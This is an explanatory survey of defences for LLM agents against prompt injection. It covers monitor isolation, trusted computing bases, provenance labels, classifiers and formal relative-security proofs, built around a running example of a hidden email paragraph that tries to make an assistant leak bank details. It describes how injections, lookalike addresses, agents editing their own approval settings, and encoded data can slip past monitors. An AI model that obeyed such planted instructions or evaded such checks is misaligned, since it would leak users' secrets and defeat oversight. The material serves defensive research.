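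The count of 65 depends on how textbooks divide up the subject, and the experiments tested whether boundaries hold, not how often attacks succeed, so the count doesn't measure risk. The verdicts concern only the inside of the agent, so a sandbox around the whole agent changes none of them. A monitor outside an agent can therefore be sound even if the agent does badly on this list, but a monitor built into it shares the agent's weaknesses.

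### Keeping the agent away from the monitor

To be tamper-proof, as Anderson requires, a monitor on the same machine as the agent needs at least its own process and its own user account. If it runs inside the agent's process, any code in that process could change the policy in memory, skip the check or call a tool directly. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as an example of a policy engine that runs this way, and Microsoft describes the toolkit as application-level governance without isolation by the operating system's kernel. A separate process under Maria's account is better but not enough, because her other programs can usually stop it or overwrite its files.

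*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) separates the monitor from the agent more strongly. It runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel and keeps the monitor outside on the host. File operations and network requests have to cross the boundary, whether they come from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote. Monitoring added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each request, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to answer.

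The agent must also be unable to write the monitor's policy and program files, or the monitor may enforce a policy that the attacker wrote. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses an agent that could edit the settings controlling which of its commands needed approval. Withdrawing one command's automatic approval did not help, because the agent could edit the file and grant it again. One remedy is a fence, a rule that withdraws chosen tools when the agent is about to read untrusted content. The fence has to remove write access to the settings and turn off automatic approval, in case the agent turned it on earlier. For Maria's assistant, it would be simpler to have another account own the policy and program files, so that the agent never has write access.

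Passwords and keys need similar protection. A monitor might hold the mail server's password, or a key that proves an approval is genuine. If the agent can read the password, it can send mail without the monitor, and if it can use the key, it can approve its own requests. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out that whether an approval is independent depends on what the agent can reach, not on the type of key. A passkey stored on the agent's machine provides no independent check, even though it looks like a second factor. Maria's phone could provide one, as long as the assistant has no access to it.

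AgentKernel, designed by Zou and colleagues, keeps the private key in a trusted component, and the agent can only request signatures. An optional version puts the key in a hardware enclave, which makes it harder to steal even if an attacker controls the operating system. That attacker might still be able to request signatures from the enclave.

If updates are not controlled, an attacker can replace the monitor instead of defeating it. The account that installs new versions should check their signatures, and the agent should not have access to that account. Policy changes also need control. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes how Progent, a system that restricts agents' tool calls, uses a logic solver to classify each change to its policy. Changes that narrow the agent's permissions take effect automatically, while changes that expand them need approval. An attacker who can only propose changes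 could then disrupt the agent's work but could not give it new permissions.

Restarting an agent from an old saved state can also restore permissions that Maria has revoked. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), the runtime prevents this by comparing the saved permissions with the current ones and keeping only those in both.

All these measures assume that the operating system enforces accounts and file permissions, and that the interpreter runs the monitor's code as written. A compromised operating system could give the agent access to the key or alter the monitor's memory, and the monitor could not reliably detect either. The choice of operating system also matters. AgentKernel's strictest checks use eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel, which has only limited availability on Windows and macOS. Those systems would need another mechanism to provide the same guarantee.

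### A local monitor with a hosted model

Maria's assistant could use a local monitor with a model that runs on a provider's servers. The provider would see her request, the supplier's email and any bank details the assistant reads. The provider's model would also produce every proposal that reaches the monitor. Running the monitor locally only prevents the checking from exposing the data to anyone else.

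Kairos treats the connection to the model provider as part of the agent. The monitor logs this traffic but lets it through. Hempel and colleagues therefore have to assume that the provider does not collude with the attacker, since a dishonest provider could pass the bank details it receives to the attacker. They can drop this assumption if the model runs inside the virtual machine.

A guarantee about actions still holds with a hostile provider if it does not depend on how the model behaves. Shkolnikov's guarantee meets this condition, so a hostile provider could spoil Maria's summary but could not give the supplier's email the authority to send a message. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) takes the same approach and treats the model's reasoning as untrusted wherever it runs. Kairos also guarantees that, whatever the agent does, a file change or network request takes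 effect only after the monitor releases it, except for traffic on the provider's own connection.

Guarantees based on recognising data are weaker. Kairos checks messages for sensitive data by comparing their text with what the agent has read, and assumes the agent does not deliberately disguise the data. A hostile provider could have the model encode the bank details so that the comparison fails. CaMeL and FIDES have a similar weakness because they assume the planning model is not malicious. No monitor prevents a provider from choosing badly among permitted actions. If the policy allows the assistant to write to any of the firm's contacts, the provider can influence which contact receives the message.

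A local monitor may rely on an outside service. When Kairos's policy does not settle a case, the monitor consults what Hempel and colleagues call an oracle, which can be a person or a language model. In most of their tests it was GPT-4.1, a hosted model, which received the user's task and the untrusted content behind the proposed action. The policy alone released 83% of the actions in runs without an attack, so the oracle reviewed only a minority. On a set of banking tasks, open Qwen3.5 models with 27 and 35 billion parameters did about equally well as oracles, while a 9-billion-parameter version did noticeably worse with two of the three agents. A firm with suitable hardware could therefore run the oracle itself.

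Running the agent's own model locally stops the provider from seeing the data, but it doesn't remove the supplier's influence over the model. If someone planted a backdoor during training, the copy on Maria's computer has it too.

### enclawed, a local gateway

enclawed is a modified version of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects one user to chat services and language models. OpenClaw comes with connections to more than 24 chat platforms and more than 40 cloud model providers, and it loads plugins from the community without verifying their signatures. Metere thinks switching these features off is not enough, because an upgrade or a new plugin could switch them on again. His solution is to remove the forbidden modules from the source code altogether.

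The gateway activates its policy at start-up, before it loads any plugin. The gateway has two versions, and a setting it reads once at start-up determines which one runs. The open version mostly warns and keeps records. The enclaved version blocks outside connections unless the organisation has allowed them, and refuses modules without a valid signature. A module that needs network access must also declare which hosts it will contact. The intended setup uses only language models on the organisation's own hardware.

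This order matters because the gateway loads the plugins into a process that its policy has already restricted. But the gateway would still load a plugin that had a valid signature and a serious flaw. The agent must also be unable to change the start-up setting, or an attacker could make the gateway restart in the version that only warns.

enclawed's labels mainly protect secrets. They follow the Bell–LaPadula model, in which a label has a rank $\ell$ and a set of compartments $C$, such as "payroll" or "legal". One label dominates another if

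$$\ell_a \ge \ell_b \quad \text{and} \quad C_b \subseteq C_a.$$

A program may read data if the program's label dominates the data's label, and may write to a place only if the place's label dominates the program's. Combined data takes the lowest label that dominates the labels of all its parts. If Maria's firm marks the bank details as confidential and outside addresses as public, a message that contains the details is confidential, and the gateway may not send it to a public address.

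These labels do not record whether an outsider wrote a piece of text. Metere mentions Biba's integrity rules, which Shkolnikov's monitor relies on, as future work. The supplier's email might therefore still get Maria's assistant to delete a file or send a misleading message that contains nothing confidential. enclawed screens for injected instructions using keywords and patterns, but Metere deliberately kept this layer thin and suggests adding specialised tools. enclawed also lets a person pause an agent or require approval for its actions.

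The code passed all 356 of Metere's tests, 95 of which imitate attacks such as forging a signature or getting around the network restrictions. The tests are useful for checking the code, but they do not measure how often an attacker could mislead a live assistant.

Metere also says that enclawed is not a certified product. An organisation that needs certification must still supply accredited hardware, validated cryptographic modules, certified facilities, an evaluation by a qualified assessor and approval from its own management. Maria's small firm may not need the certificates, but it still needs a computer that nobody has tampered with and a person responsible for the settings.

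### What four systems declare trusted

Comparing what different designs declare trusted helps find components that one of them has overlooked. Kairos encloses an existing agent. APPA (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, *APPA*, 2026) checks labels before each tool call and again when the result arrives. Agent libOS is a runtime for agents that can write new tools and start other agents. AgentKernel is a proposed layer between agents and the operating system that handles identity, inputs, memory and actions, but its designers have not yet published a full evaluation.

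| System | Declared trusted | Declared untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos | Isolation layer, monitor, host | Agent and its model; the oracle is also outside the TCB |
| APPA | Monitor engine, deployment profiles, tool contracts, authority resolvers, registered data transformations | Model, raw client inputs, unvetted tool responses |
| Agent libOS | Runtime and host-side setup code, permission issuers, human approver, tool and service providers within declared limits, accepted modules, Python interpreter, storage, host operating system, database administrator, the graphical interface and its dependencies if enabled | Model output, skills, generated code, repository contents, remote data |
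| AgentKernel | Identity registry, Agent Kernel, adapters for model, tools and storage, eBPF, cryptography; later also language-model classifiers | Agent, its model and application code |

The lists differ partly because the systems guarantee different things. Kairos's short list is enough to guarantee only that everything passes through the monitor and that nothing takes effect before the monitor releases it. If Maria's firm also wants the monitor to release only the right actions, the policy and any decisions the oracle makes must also be correct.

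The guarantee in APPA is that actions respect their labels, so its list of trusted components includes the tool contracts, which declare what each tool reads and does. If a mail tool also reads a confidential ledger but its contract omits this, the monitor may approve a message it should have blocked. The list omits the operating system and the interpreter, although APPA could not work without them.

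Agent libOS's list of what must be trusted is long because the system does more and Zhang names more of what it depends on. Some actions need human approval, so a careless approver can let something harmful through. The system keeps records in a database, which an administrator with direct access can change. Some tools run as ordinary programs under the host's account, including local tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Zhang does not claim that Agent libOS confines these tools as strictly as an operating system's kernel could.

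To limit the damage from untrusted parts, Agent libOS separates what an agent can ask for from what it may do. An action needs a matching permission, must fall within the limits of the task and the budget, and must satisfy the policy or have a person's approval. Approval can't make up for a missing permission. Zhang reports no unauthorised effects among 119 checked in the main evaluation, and 12 safe runs out of 12 in one set of tests with a real model. These results cover only the configurations tested and don't show what would happen if a trusted component failed.

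AgentKernel trusts a remote registry so that agents from different organisations can verify each other. Anyone who stole the registry's signing key could forge any agent's identity. A firm that runs the rest of AgentKernel on its own machines therefore still depends on a service that someone else may operate.

A system with a short list of trusted components can still have a large TCB. In Kairos, the word "host" covers an operating system, the software that runs the virtual machine, a file-system layer and a network proxy. Maria's firm would learn more by starting from Agent libOS's list and crossing out the components its assistant doesn't use.

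### Language-model classifiers inside the TCB

AgentKernel includes two language-model classifiers, but Zou and colleagues leave them out of their main list of trusted components. They say that both are inside the TCB only when they discuss the design's limitations. One classifier checks whether incoming text is an attempt to manipulate the agent. The other checks whether an action fits the user's goal when fixed rules do not settle the question. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how well these classifiers withstand attacks in this role, and that the TCB as a whole is large. They suggest that stronger fixed rules might make the second classifier unnecessary. Currently, this part of the TCB fails Anderson's third requirement.

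Placing all such classifiers outside the TCB, as Sharma and Shah do, does not by itself make the system safer. If a policy lets a file leave the firm whenever a classifier judges it harmless, a wrong judgement breaks the guarantee, so the classifier is still in the TCB. Sharma and Shah accept that some policies may depend on classifiers, and say that their deterministic guarantee then covers only what the system does with the verdict. Asking a model to cite evidence doesn't solve the problem either. *The Same Zero* downgraded its rating of RARR, a system that checks whether sources support a text, because a model decides whether they do and no mechanical check confirms the model's verdict.

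A safer arrangement lets a classifier lower a label but never raise one. If the monitor has given a text the label $\ell$ and the classifier suggests $c$, the new label is

$$\ell' = \min(\ell, c) \le \ell.$$

In the earlier example, the supplier's email had the label 1. Suppose the hidden paragraph causes the classifier to misclassify the email as coming from the operator and output 3. The label stays at 1, because $\min(1, 3) = 1$. If the classifier wrongly flags an honest email as suspicious and outputs 0, the label falls to 0, and the assistant may refuse to do something useful. Because the classifier can only lower a label, its mistakes can waste Maria's time but can't give an attacker more authority.

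Kravchenko and colleagues prove a similar rule for APPA, under which a registered classifier can never raise a label the system has already established. But it can label a tool result that arrived without a label, up to a ceiling the operator set in advance. The classifier remains part of the TCB in that case, because an attacker who fools it can gain as much trust as the ceiling allows.

Some tasks require a higher label, for example when Maria wants to use an address from an email. *Causality Laundering* (2026) argues that whatever raises the label must be outside the language model's control and resistant to manipulation. It suggests that permission to raise the label should apply only to a specific value or transformation. Maria could then confirm one address without endorsing the rest of the email.

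Kairos's results suggest that never letting a model permit anything would greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos completed 85.1% of AgentDojo's tasks when there was no attack. This fell to 42.7% when Hempel and colleagues removed the oracle and refused every case that the policy left undecided. The share of successful attacks did not change measurably, so the oracle appeared to add little risk on this benchmark.

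A harder test with GPT-4o-mini as the agent used attacks that another model rewrote over six rounds. They succeeded in 8.8% of cases with the defence and 52.4% without it. The attacks that still succeeded involved tasks in which the user had asked the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the attacker's instructions in the document as the user's own. Hempel and colleagues consider 8.8% a lower bound, because the attacker could see only whether each attempt had worked. The oracle in Kairos cannot override an explicit prohibition in the policy, so Maria's firm could forbid payments to new accounts outright and leave less dangerous decisions to the oracle.

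## Labelling inputs by where they came from

The monitor receives a piece of text and a label, and it cannot check whether the label is right. If the host gives the supplier's email label 1, the monitor blocks the message with the bank details, but if the host gives the same email label 2, the same rule lets the message out. Reading the text would not let the monitor verify the label, because an attacker can write an email that sounds exactly like Maria.

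A second check on the monitor's decisions does not catch wrong source labels. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with a separate verifier that recomputes the monitor's decisions from a log. The verifier uses the same labelling rules as the component it checks, so it repeats any mistake in those rules. Li and colleagues count correct source labels among the assumptions that no automatic check can verify. The code that assigns labels is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

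### From source to label

The host first has to establish who the source is. That is easy for Maria's request, which arrives through a window where she has logged in. It is harder for email, because the sender writes the "From" line. A mail server can verify the sending domain, but the domain may be a lookalike. A verified supplier is still an outsider, so even his genuine emails get label 1.

The host labels each input according to the channel it arrived through and stores the label in a field separate from the text. Text in an email written to look like it came from the operator therefore doesn't change the label.

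The label also has to stay attached to the value. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) does this with handles, which are names for stored results that nobody can change. The agent proposes a call using handles, and the system looks up each value, its label and the call that produced it. Two results with identical text have different handles, so an attacker can't obtain a trusted label by copying the wording of a trusted document.

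Finally, the label has to stay with an input through copying, summarising and storage. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a monitor that records each value's sources, its trust level and any requirements it has not yet met. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps the sources and unmet requirements of both and takes the lower trust level.

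If Maria's assistant saves its summary of the supplier's email to a file, the file also needs label 1. Otherwise, the assistant could treat the hidden paragraph as part of the firm's own document the next day. In a controlled test, PACT stopped every attack with this tracking on, and 80% of attacks when Fan and colleagues turned off tracking between steps. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row a value has passed through, and treats two or more as a sign that somebody is trying to hide where an injection came from.

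Labelling is a lot of work for whoever sets up the assistant. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that labelling everything before the system runs is a heavy burden, and that leaving it to end users assumes they know which tools to trust. Most labelling errors come from people taking shortcuts to avoid this work.

### Common labelling errors

One shortcut is to label text by the tool that fetched it. The firm installed the mail reader and trusts it, so the host gives everything the reader returns label 2. The hidden paragraph then gets label 2, which meets the threshold for sending mail, and the bank details leave the firm. Shivakumar and colleagues point out that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text an attacker wrote. The label should therefore depend on who can write the text a tool returns, not on whether the tool's code works properly.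 In PACT's tests, too much trust in tool output was the most important remaining failure, even though the system gives low labels by default to tools that read messages, files and web pages.

Some sources do need authority. In Agenra's main example, an agent may send a report only to the address that a designated directory lists for the recipient, Alice. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised directory can supply the wrong address even when the monitor follows its rules correctly. Suppose Maria's firm has a similar directory that suppliers can update online, and an attacker breaks into the supplier's account and changes the address listed there. When Maria asks the assistant to send the supplier the March statement, the host gives the directory entry label 2 and the monitor approves the attacker's address. Agenra cancels an address if a later lookup returns a different one,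 but this can't catch an entry that was already wrong at the first lookup.

A shared calendar has the same problem if outsiders can send invitations, since a description field can hold a hidden paragraph just as an email can. The safe label for a shared source is the lowest label of anyone who can write to it. If that is too strict, the firm can label fields separately and let only its own staff edit the ones that determine where money and documents go.

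Maria can also cause a labelling error herself. If she pastes the supplier's email into the chat box, she also pastes the hidden paragraph in white text. A host that labels everything in the box as hers gives that paragraph label 2, and the monitor lets the bank details out. Shkolnikov's separate label for pasted data prevents this only if the interface can tell pasted text from typed text. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents' long-term memory, treats each form field a user fills in as one unit, and does the same for a command without fields. A separate field for pasted material would help under that scheme, because an email pasted into a command would otherwise be hard to separate from the words around it.

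The last common error is giving one label to a document with several authors. Suppose Maria starts an email thread, and the supplier's reply quotes her email but inserts a sentence she never wrote into the quote. If the host labels the thread by the person who started it, the forged sentence has Maria's authority, and the monitor may send the bank details as a result. If the host gives the whole thread label 1, the attack fails, but any real instructions from Maria in the thread also lose their authority.

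Web pages mix content from different authors even more. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, study agents that work from screenshots, where a site's own buttons appear beside strangers' posts. They count a region as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. Their system, SA-CUA, starts with the page content hidden from the planning model and reveals only regions that fixed rules identify as trusted. A language model proposes most of these rules from the page's structure with the text removed, so the wording of a post can't influence them at that stage. Any region the rules miss stays hidden, which may stop the agent from finishing a task but doesn't expose the agent to an attack. With Qwen3.8-27B, this method left no untrusted free text visible, while an earlier method that hides regions it identifies as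 untrusted and shows everything else left 44.1% visible.

SA-CUA also reveals items such as prices and dates, regardless of who wrote them, because they are too short to contain an instruction. But a price can still be false, so if Maria's assistant paid whatever amount appeared in such a field, an attacker who could edit the field could choose the amount.

### What happens to provenance inside a model

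Labels cannot follow a value through a language model, because once the supplier's email is in the context, nothing in the output shows which text shaped it. Even if a proposed address appears in Maria's request, an attacker may have chosen it. Suppose her request mentions both Jonas and the firm's outside accountant, and asks the assistant to send the summary to Jonas. A hidden sentence in the email says the accountant should get it instead, so the model proposes the accountant's address, which Maria typed herself. Fan and colleagues exclude from PACT's guarantee a related attack in which the model calls a dangerous tool using only trusted values.

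### Three remedies and what they cost

The safest remedy is to give everything the model produces the meet of all the labels in its context. This covers both the origin of a string and the reason the model chose it, but it blocks much legitimate work. Fan and colleagues measured this effect on scenarios that mixed trusted and untrusted content, with the correct source of every value supplied. A monitor that treated each tool call as a single unit let 8.3% of the harmless tasks finish. Checking each argument according to its role, so that a web page could supply the body of a message but not the recipient, raised this to 100%. Both versions stopped every attack. However, the second result depends on knowing where each argument came from, and the model loses that information.

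Another remedy is to compare the values in a proposed call with recorded values whose sources are known. PACT looks for exact matches first, then applies fixed rules for common changes, then uses a language model for the remaining arguments. When the source is uncertain, it uses the lower label. It identified the source correctly 77.4% of the time on 20 real tools. The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed with three of the tested models.

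| Model | No defence | PACT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4 | 38.1 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4 | 42.3 | 28.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 | 46.4 | 30.9 |

PACT and CaMeL both stopped all 27 attacks with these models, but the attacks were weak. Only one succeeded against each undefended Qwen model and three against GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL's scores are far below the 77% in its original paper, so they reflect this set-up more than CaMeL in general. Fan and colleagues describe FIDES as applying one rule to a whole call, although Costa and colleagues' example applies different rules to the recipient and the message.

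The remaining option is to keep untrusted values away from the planning model and give it opaque references, as CaMeL and FIDES do. The model only passes these references around, so the source of each value stays known. However, the planner can't act on what it hasn't read. Kravchenko and colleagues tested two configurations of FIDES with ordinary prompts on AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks. The first only tracked labels, and the second also hid untrusted values and added security instructions. Task completion was 55.8% with the first and 26.7% with the second for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 70.8% and 40.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell only from 72.5% to 65.8%.

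How much a system hides from its planner greatly affects how many tasks it completes. On one benchmark of computer-use tasks, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, while a version of CaMeL whose planner sees nothing of the screen completed 18.5%. No attack succeeded against SA-CUA. Part of its higher completion rate comes from a procedure for raising the labels of untrusted values.

### How PACE tracks values

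PACE, the monitor by Li and colleagues, relies on matching values to trace where a call's arguments came from. When the agent proposes a call, PACE first freezes the arguments so they can't change between the check and the action. It then compares each argument with the values recorded during the session, whose origins the deployer set. A match links the argument to the earlier value and to everything that value came from. If there is no match, PACE records the argument as a new value without a history. It builds a graph from these links and looks for paths from untrusted or secret sources to a harmful effect.

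This labelling can fail when the model rewrites text. If the supplier's email spells out an address as "billing at supplier dot example" and the model turns it into a normal address, the strings do not match and the graph has no link back to the email. A separate search for secrets recognises a fixed list of encodings such as base64, but it misses paraphrases, translations and short fragments. It can also raise false alarms when a short secret appears in harmless text.

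A second check covers some of these gaps. PACE uses the user's authenticated request to determine which effects the user has authorised, on which resources and within what budget. Nothing the model writes can extend this list. This check would reject the rewritten address if Maria's request did not authorise writing to it.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. The attack success rate with PACE was the lowest, or tied for lowest, in 76 of 79 comparisons. Against the most successful type of attack on AgentDojo, PACE reduced the rate from 48.0% to 0% for Qwen-3.8-27B, from 99.8% to 5.1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 100% to 8.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Across the full benchmarks, task completion fell by less than three percentage points. In a small test on one model, adaptive attacks succeeded in none of 30 cases with PACE, compared with 21 without it. With so few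 cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%.

These results are weaker evidence for provenance tracking than they seem, because most of the measured protection comes from comparing actions with what the user asked for. Li and colleagues also tested the parts of PACE separately on 1,167 cases with Qwen. On AgentDojo, path tracking alone reduced task completion from 76.8% to 13.6% because it blocked most legitimate calls. With only the check against the user's request, completion was 64.6%. No AgentDojo attack succeeded with either check alone. On PASB, a benchmark for personal assistants, attacks succeeded 41.4% of the time without a defence, 31.0% with path tracking alone and never with the request check alone.

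The tested version also lacks part of the proved guarantee. In the certified version, a call can proceed only if no recorded path leads from an untrusted source to a harmful effect. The tested version lets the request check restore calls that path tracking has blocked, which is how it completes so much more work. A restored call still matches the user's authority, but an untrusted source may have influenced it.

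### Tools nobody has labelled

Maria's firm might connect an old invoicing tool for which nobody has declared a label. *Agent-Sentry* treats any source it can't identify as hostile, which is safe but can block useful work immediately. APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, marks the tool's output as "unknown". This is a record that the question is still open, and has no place in the ranking between trusted and suspicious. APPA keeps the label established so far, $L$, together with the set of unresolved sources, $U$, and combines two such records as

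$$(L \wedge L',\ U \cup U').$$

The assistant can read and compare invoices while a label is missing. APPA runs a registered procedure, called a cast, only when the assistant proposes an action that depends on the missing label. The cast assigns a label no higher than a ceiling set by the operator. If no cast applies or the cast fails, APPA refuses the action.

If an action fails because the label is too low, reading more won't help the agent, since further inputs never raise the meet. APPA instead searches for another permitted way forward. It can ask a registered authority, such as a manager or a fixed rule, to approve that exact call without changing any label. It can also use a registered transformation to produce a clean version of the data, or a cast if the label is unknown.

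The assistant can also avoid lowering its label by reading the email in a temporary branch, a copy of the conversation that APPA later discards. Before the branch opens the supplier's message, the main conversation fixes a form with two fields, one for whether the delivery is late and one for the new date. The branch can return only those two values, so the text of the hidden paragraph can't reach the main conversation. The paragraph can still make the branch return a false date, because APPA checks only that the field contains a date. The operator decides separately whether the answer deserves a higher label.

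These recovery steps account for much of APPA's usefulness. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 88% of the runs on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office workflows. The completion rate fell to 35.0% without suggested remedies and to 56.5% without branches. No attack succeeded in any of these versions. Kravchenko and colleagues report no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs overall, but the runs repeat only 44 task designs under policies they wrote themselves.

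### Tools that remember earlier calls

Most systems label a tool's reply according to the tool and the inputs of the current call, which assumes that the reply depends on nothing else. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a malicious tool can exploit this assumption. The paper describes a text-recognition tool that did its job properly but also kept documents from earlier calls and later hid them in a request to a server it was allowed to contact. The tool had a valid signature, which proves who published it but not what it does. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts the servers a tool may contact, failed to stop the leak in every trial.

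In Maria's case, such a tool might read a bank statement and later a public brochure. If its second reply contains the account number but the host labels that reply public, like the brochure, the monitor will let the assistant send the reply to anyone.

This concerns confidentiality, so the labels here are sets of categories such as "finance". An item $x$ may go to a destination $d$ only if its label $\ell(x)$ lies within the destination's clearance $c(d)$. A remote server may remember anything it was ever allowed to receive, so Aun and colleagues give each of its replies the worst-case label, which is the server's entire clearance. If a tool has received the items in $X$, replies from the servers in $E$ and stored data $\sigma$, its output has the label

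$$\bigcup_{x \in X} \ell(x)\ \cup\ \bigcup_{e \in E} c(e)\ \cup\ \ell(\sigma).$$

If the text-recognition server may receive financial documents, every reply from it has the label "finance", including the text of the brochure. Maria's assistant then can't send that text to a customer without special approval. The firm could avoid this by using separate services for confidential and public documents.

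For tools that run locally, Aun and colleagues have a less restrictive solution. They run each call in fresh copies of the tool and give each copy only the data that its destination may see. They prove that a server then receives nothing outside its clearance, provided that the isolation works and the label policy is correct. The proof does not cover timing leaks. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the weaker defences they tried leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs.

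The same reasoning applies to integrity labels. A server that stores text from many customers could repeat a stranger's hidden paragraph in its answer to Maria, so its replies should have the lowest integrity label of anyone who can write to the server.

### Who may raise a label

Some legitimate tasks are impossible unless somebody can raise a label. If Maria wants to use the address in the supplier's signature, she can confirm it through a prompt that the email can't imitate or answer. The confirmation should cover as little as possible. *PerMIT* separates values the user typed from values she only confirmed, and a confirmed value may go only to the tools covered by the confirmation. An address confirmed for sending a statement could not then be used to change the supplier's payment details. PACT issues a certificate that lists the failed requirement, the procedure that approved the value,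 the kind of argument the value may fill and the highest trust level it can have. The value's original sources stay on record.

Seip and colleagues raise labels without asking the user each time. A component that has not seen the untrusted value works out from trusted sources what the value should be, and ordinary code then compares the two. For the supplier's address, the expected value could come from the firm's contact list. An address at a lookalike domain then fails the comparison, whatever the email says. The attacker can make the comparison fail but can't get a value of his own choosing through it.

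This works only if a trusted source already has the answer, so it doesn't help with a new supplier. Seip and colleagues also accept the planning model's knowledge as a trusted source, for example to confirm the name of a software package. Any guarantee about such values depends on that knowledge being correct.

A program called a sanitiser can also raise a label by cleaning the data. In Agenra's example, the sanitiser copies approved fields from a confidential report and labels the copy public, while the original stays confidential. Shivakumar and colleagues have machine-checked proofs for the core of their monitor, but they still have to trust the sanitiser, because changing a label does not remove a secret. If the sanitiser copies a field that should stay confidential, the monitor will apply its rules correctly and still treat that field as public.

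The same is true of a sanitiser that removes hidden text from emails and raises their label to 2. If it removes white text but misses text in a one-point font, the attacker's paragraph gets label 2 and the bank details leave the firm. A failure in the sanitiser breaks the guarantee however carefully the monitor is verified, so the sanitiser is in the TCB.

The host must also control what goes into the sanitiser. Agenra's example policy requires the body of the message to come directly from the sanitiser, but it does not restrict where the sanitiser's input comes from. An agent could therefore pass an attacker's text through the sanitiser and send the result to Alice as the report. Shivakumar and colleagues found that also requiring the input to come from the operation that reads the private report closes this gap and still allows all six legitimate ways of delivering the report.

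## Isolating sessions and stored memory

A correct label on the supplier's email helps only as long as the monitor keeps a record that the model has read it. Because of the meet rule, reading one outside email stops Maria's assistant from sending mail for the rest of the day. The host usually gets around this by opening a new session with an empty context, and the monitor then restores the assistant's tools.

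The monitor must trust the host to report correctly whether a session is new. It can't tell that a "summary of earlier conversations" paraphrases yesterday's email. If the host presents that summary as part of a clean session, the monitor restores permission to send mail even though the summary still passes the model the instruction hidden in that email.

Taint therefore has to start no later than the first untrusted read and last until everything derived from that read is gone. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, turns this into exact conditions for a mathematical model of agents. Taint is off at the start, switches on when the monitor allows an untrusted read, and stays on until a fresh session. The monitor has a deny mode, in which it refuses a chosen class of tool calls, and at every step

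$$\text{tainted} \Rightarrow \text{deny mode}.$$

A monitor that enters deny mode too early, or stays in it too long, only wastes Maria's time, but she can lose the bank details if it enters one step too late.

### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

To prove that such a monitor works, one first needs to define a leak. Noninterference is too strict a definition for most assistants. If Maria has told hers to answer meeting requests with her free hours, what outsiders receive depends on her private calendar. Noninterference forbids this, even though she intended it. One could instead specify what each task may release, but somebody would have to do that for every task.

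Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent instead. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model reads untrusted content as data and never follows instructions in it. Anything the reference agent discloses counts as part of the task.

For a run $r$ of an agent, let $S(r)$ be the secrets, $A(r)$ the text the attacker supplied and $O(r)$ what the attacker observed. Two runs leak if the attacker did the same thing in both and saw something different:

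$$A(r_1) = A(r_2) \quad\text{and}\quad O(r_1) \neq O(r_2).$$

The real agent is relatively secure if, for every leaking pair $r_1, r_2$, the reference also has a leaking pair $v_1, v_2$ with the same secrets, $S(v_i) = S(r_i)$, and the same initial stored memory. The attacker's text may differ between the real and reference runs.

In the variant of Maria's case where the assistant fetches a web address with the bank details appended, the assistant fails. The reference only writes a summary and fetches nothing, so no email would make it reveal anything. The calendar assistant passes even if a hidden instruction makes it send the calendar, because an honest meeting request would have made the reference send it too. It fails if the instruction makes it add a password reset code, because no email would make the reference send that code.

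Letting the reference use different text can let an injected disclosure pass. Suppose an assistant tells anyone who guesses a code whether the guess is right, and an injection makes it reveal the whole code. For any two codes, the reference's replies differ if the attacker happens to guess one of them, so the disclosure passes. Dongol gives a stricter version, uniform relative security, which rejects this agent because the reference's input must not depend on the secret.

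The test also doesn't measure usefulness. A monitor that refuses everything passes, since the reference runs under the same monitor and is equally useless. Nor can a firm establish security by checking its tools one at a time. An agent that may only read the inbox is secure, and so is one that may only fetch web pages, but Maria's agent can do both and leaks. Removing a tool can also make a secure agent insecure. If the plan sends the attacker a report by design, an injected fetch carrying the same report discloses nothing new. Once the firm removes the sending tool, the reference no longer discloses the report, and the fetch becomes a leak.

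### The fence theorem

In this model, the fence takes effect when the monitor allows the first untrusted read. The theorem requires that the fence withdraw every tool an injected instruction could call, and that no later trusted input restore any of them. The agent is then relatively secure for every plan, whichever pieces of text its model mistakes for instructions.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. They behave identically until the first untrusted read. After that, any injected call is for a tool the fence has withdrawn, so the monitor refuses it without changing its state. The reference waits for one step, and then both agents continue with the plan. The attacker sees the same messages from both. The same argument proves the uniform version.

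Three conditions limit what the theorem covers:

- **The plan exists beforehand.** As in CaMeL, a trusted planner fixes the steps before the assistant opens any email. The planner never revises them in the light of what the email contains.
- **Each injection is a single tool call.** An injection that could run several steps and change the agent's stored values wouldn't need a call of its own. It could put the bank details into a message the plan was about to send anyway, and the fence would let the plan's message through. Dongol proves a version for longer injections, but only if the host discards everything they write and the fence covers reading as well as sending.
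- **The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.** What an injected call contains may depend on any secret in memory. When the model makes the call may not depend on a secret or on the monitor's earlier answers.

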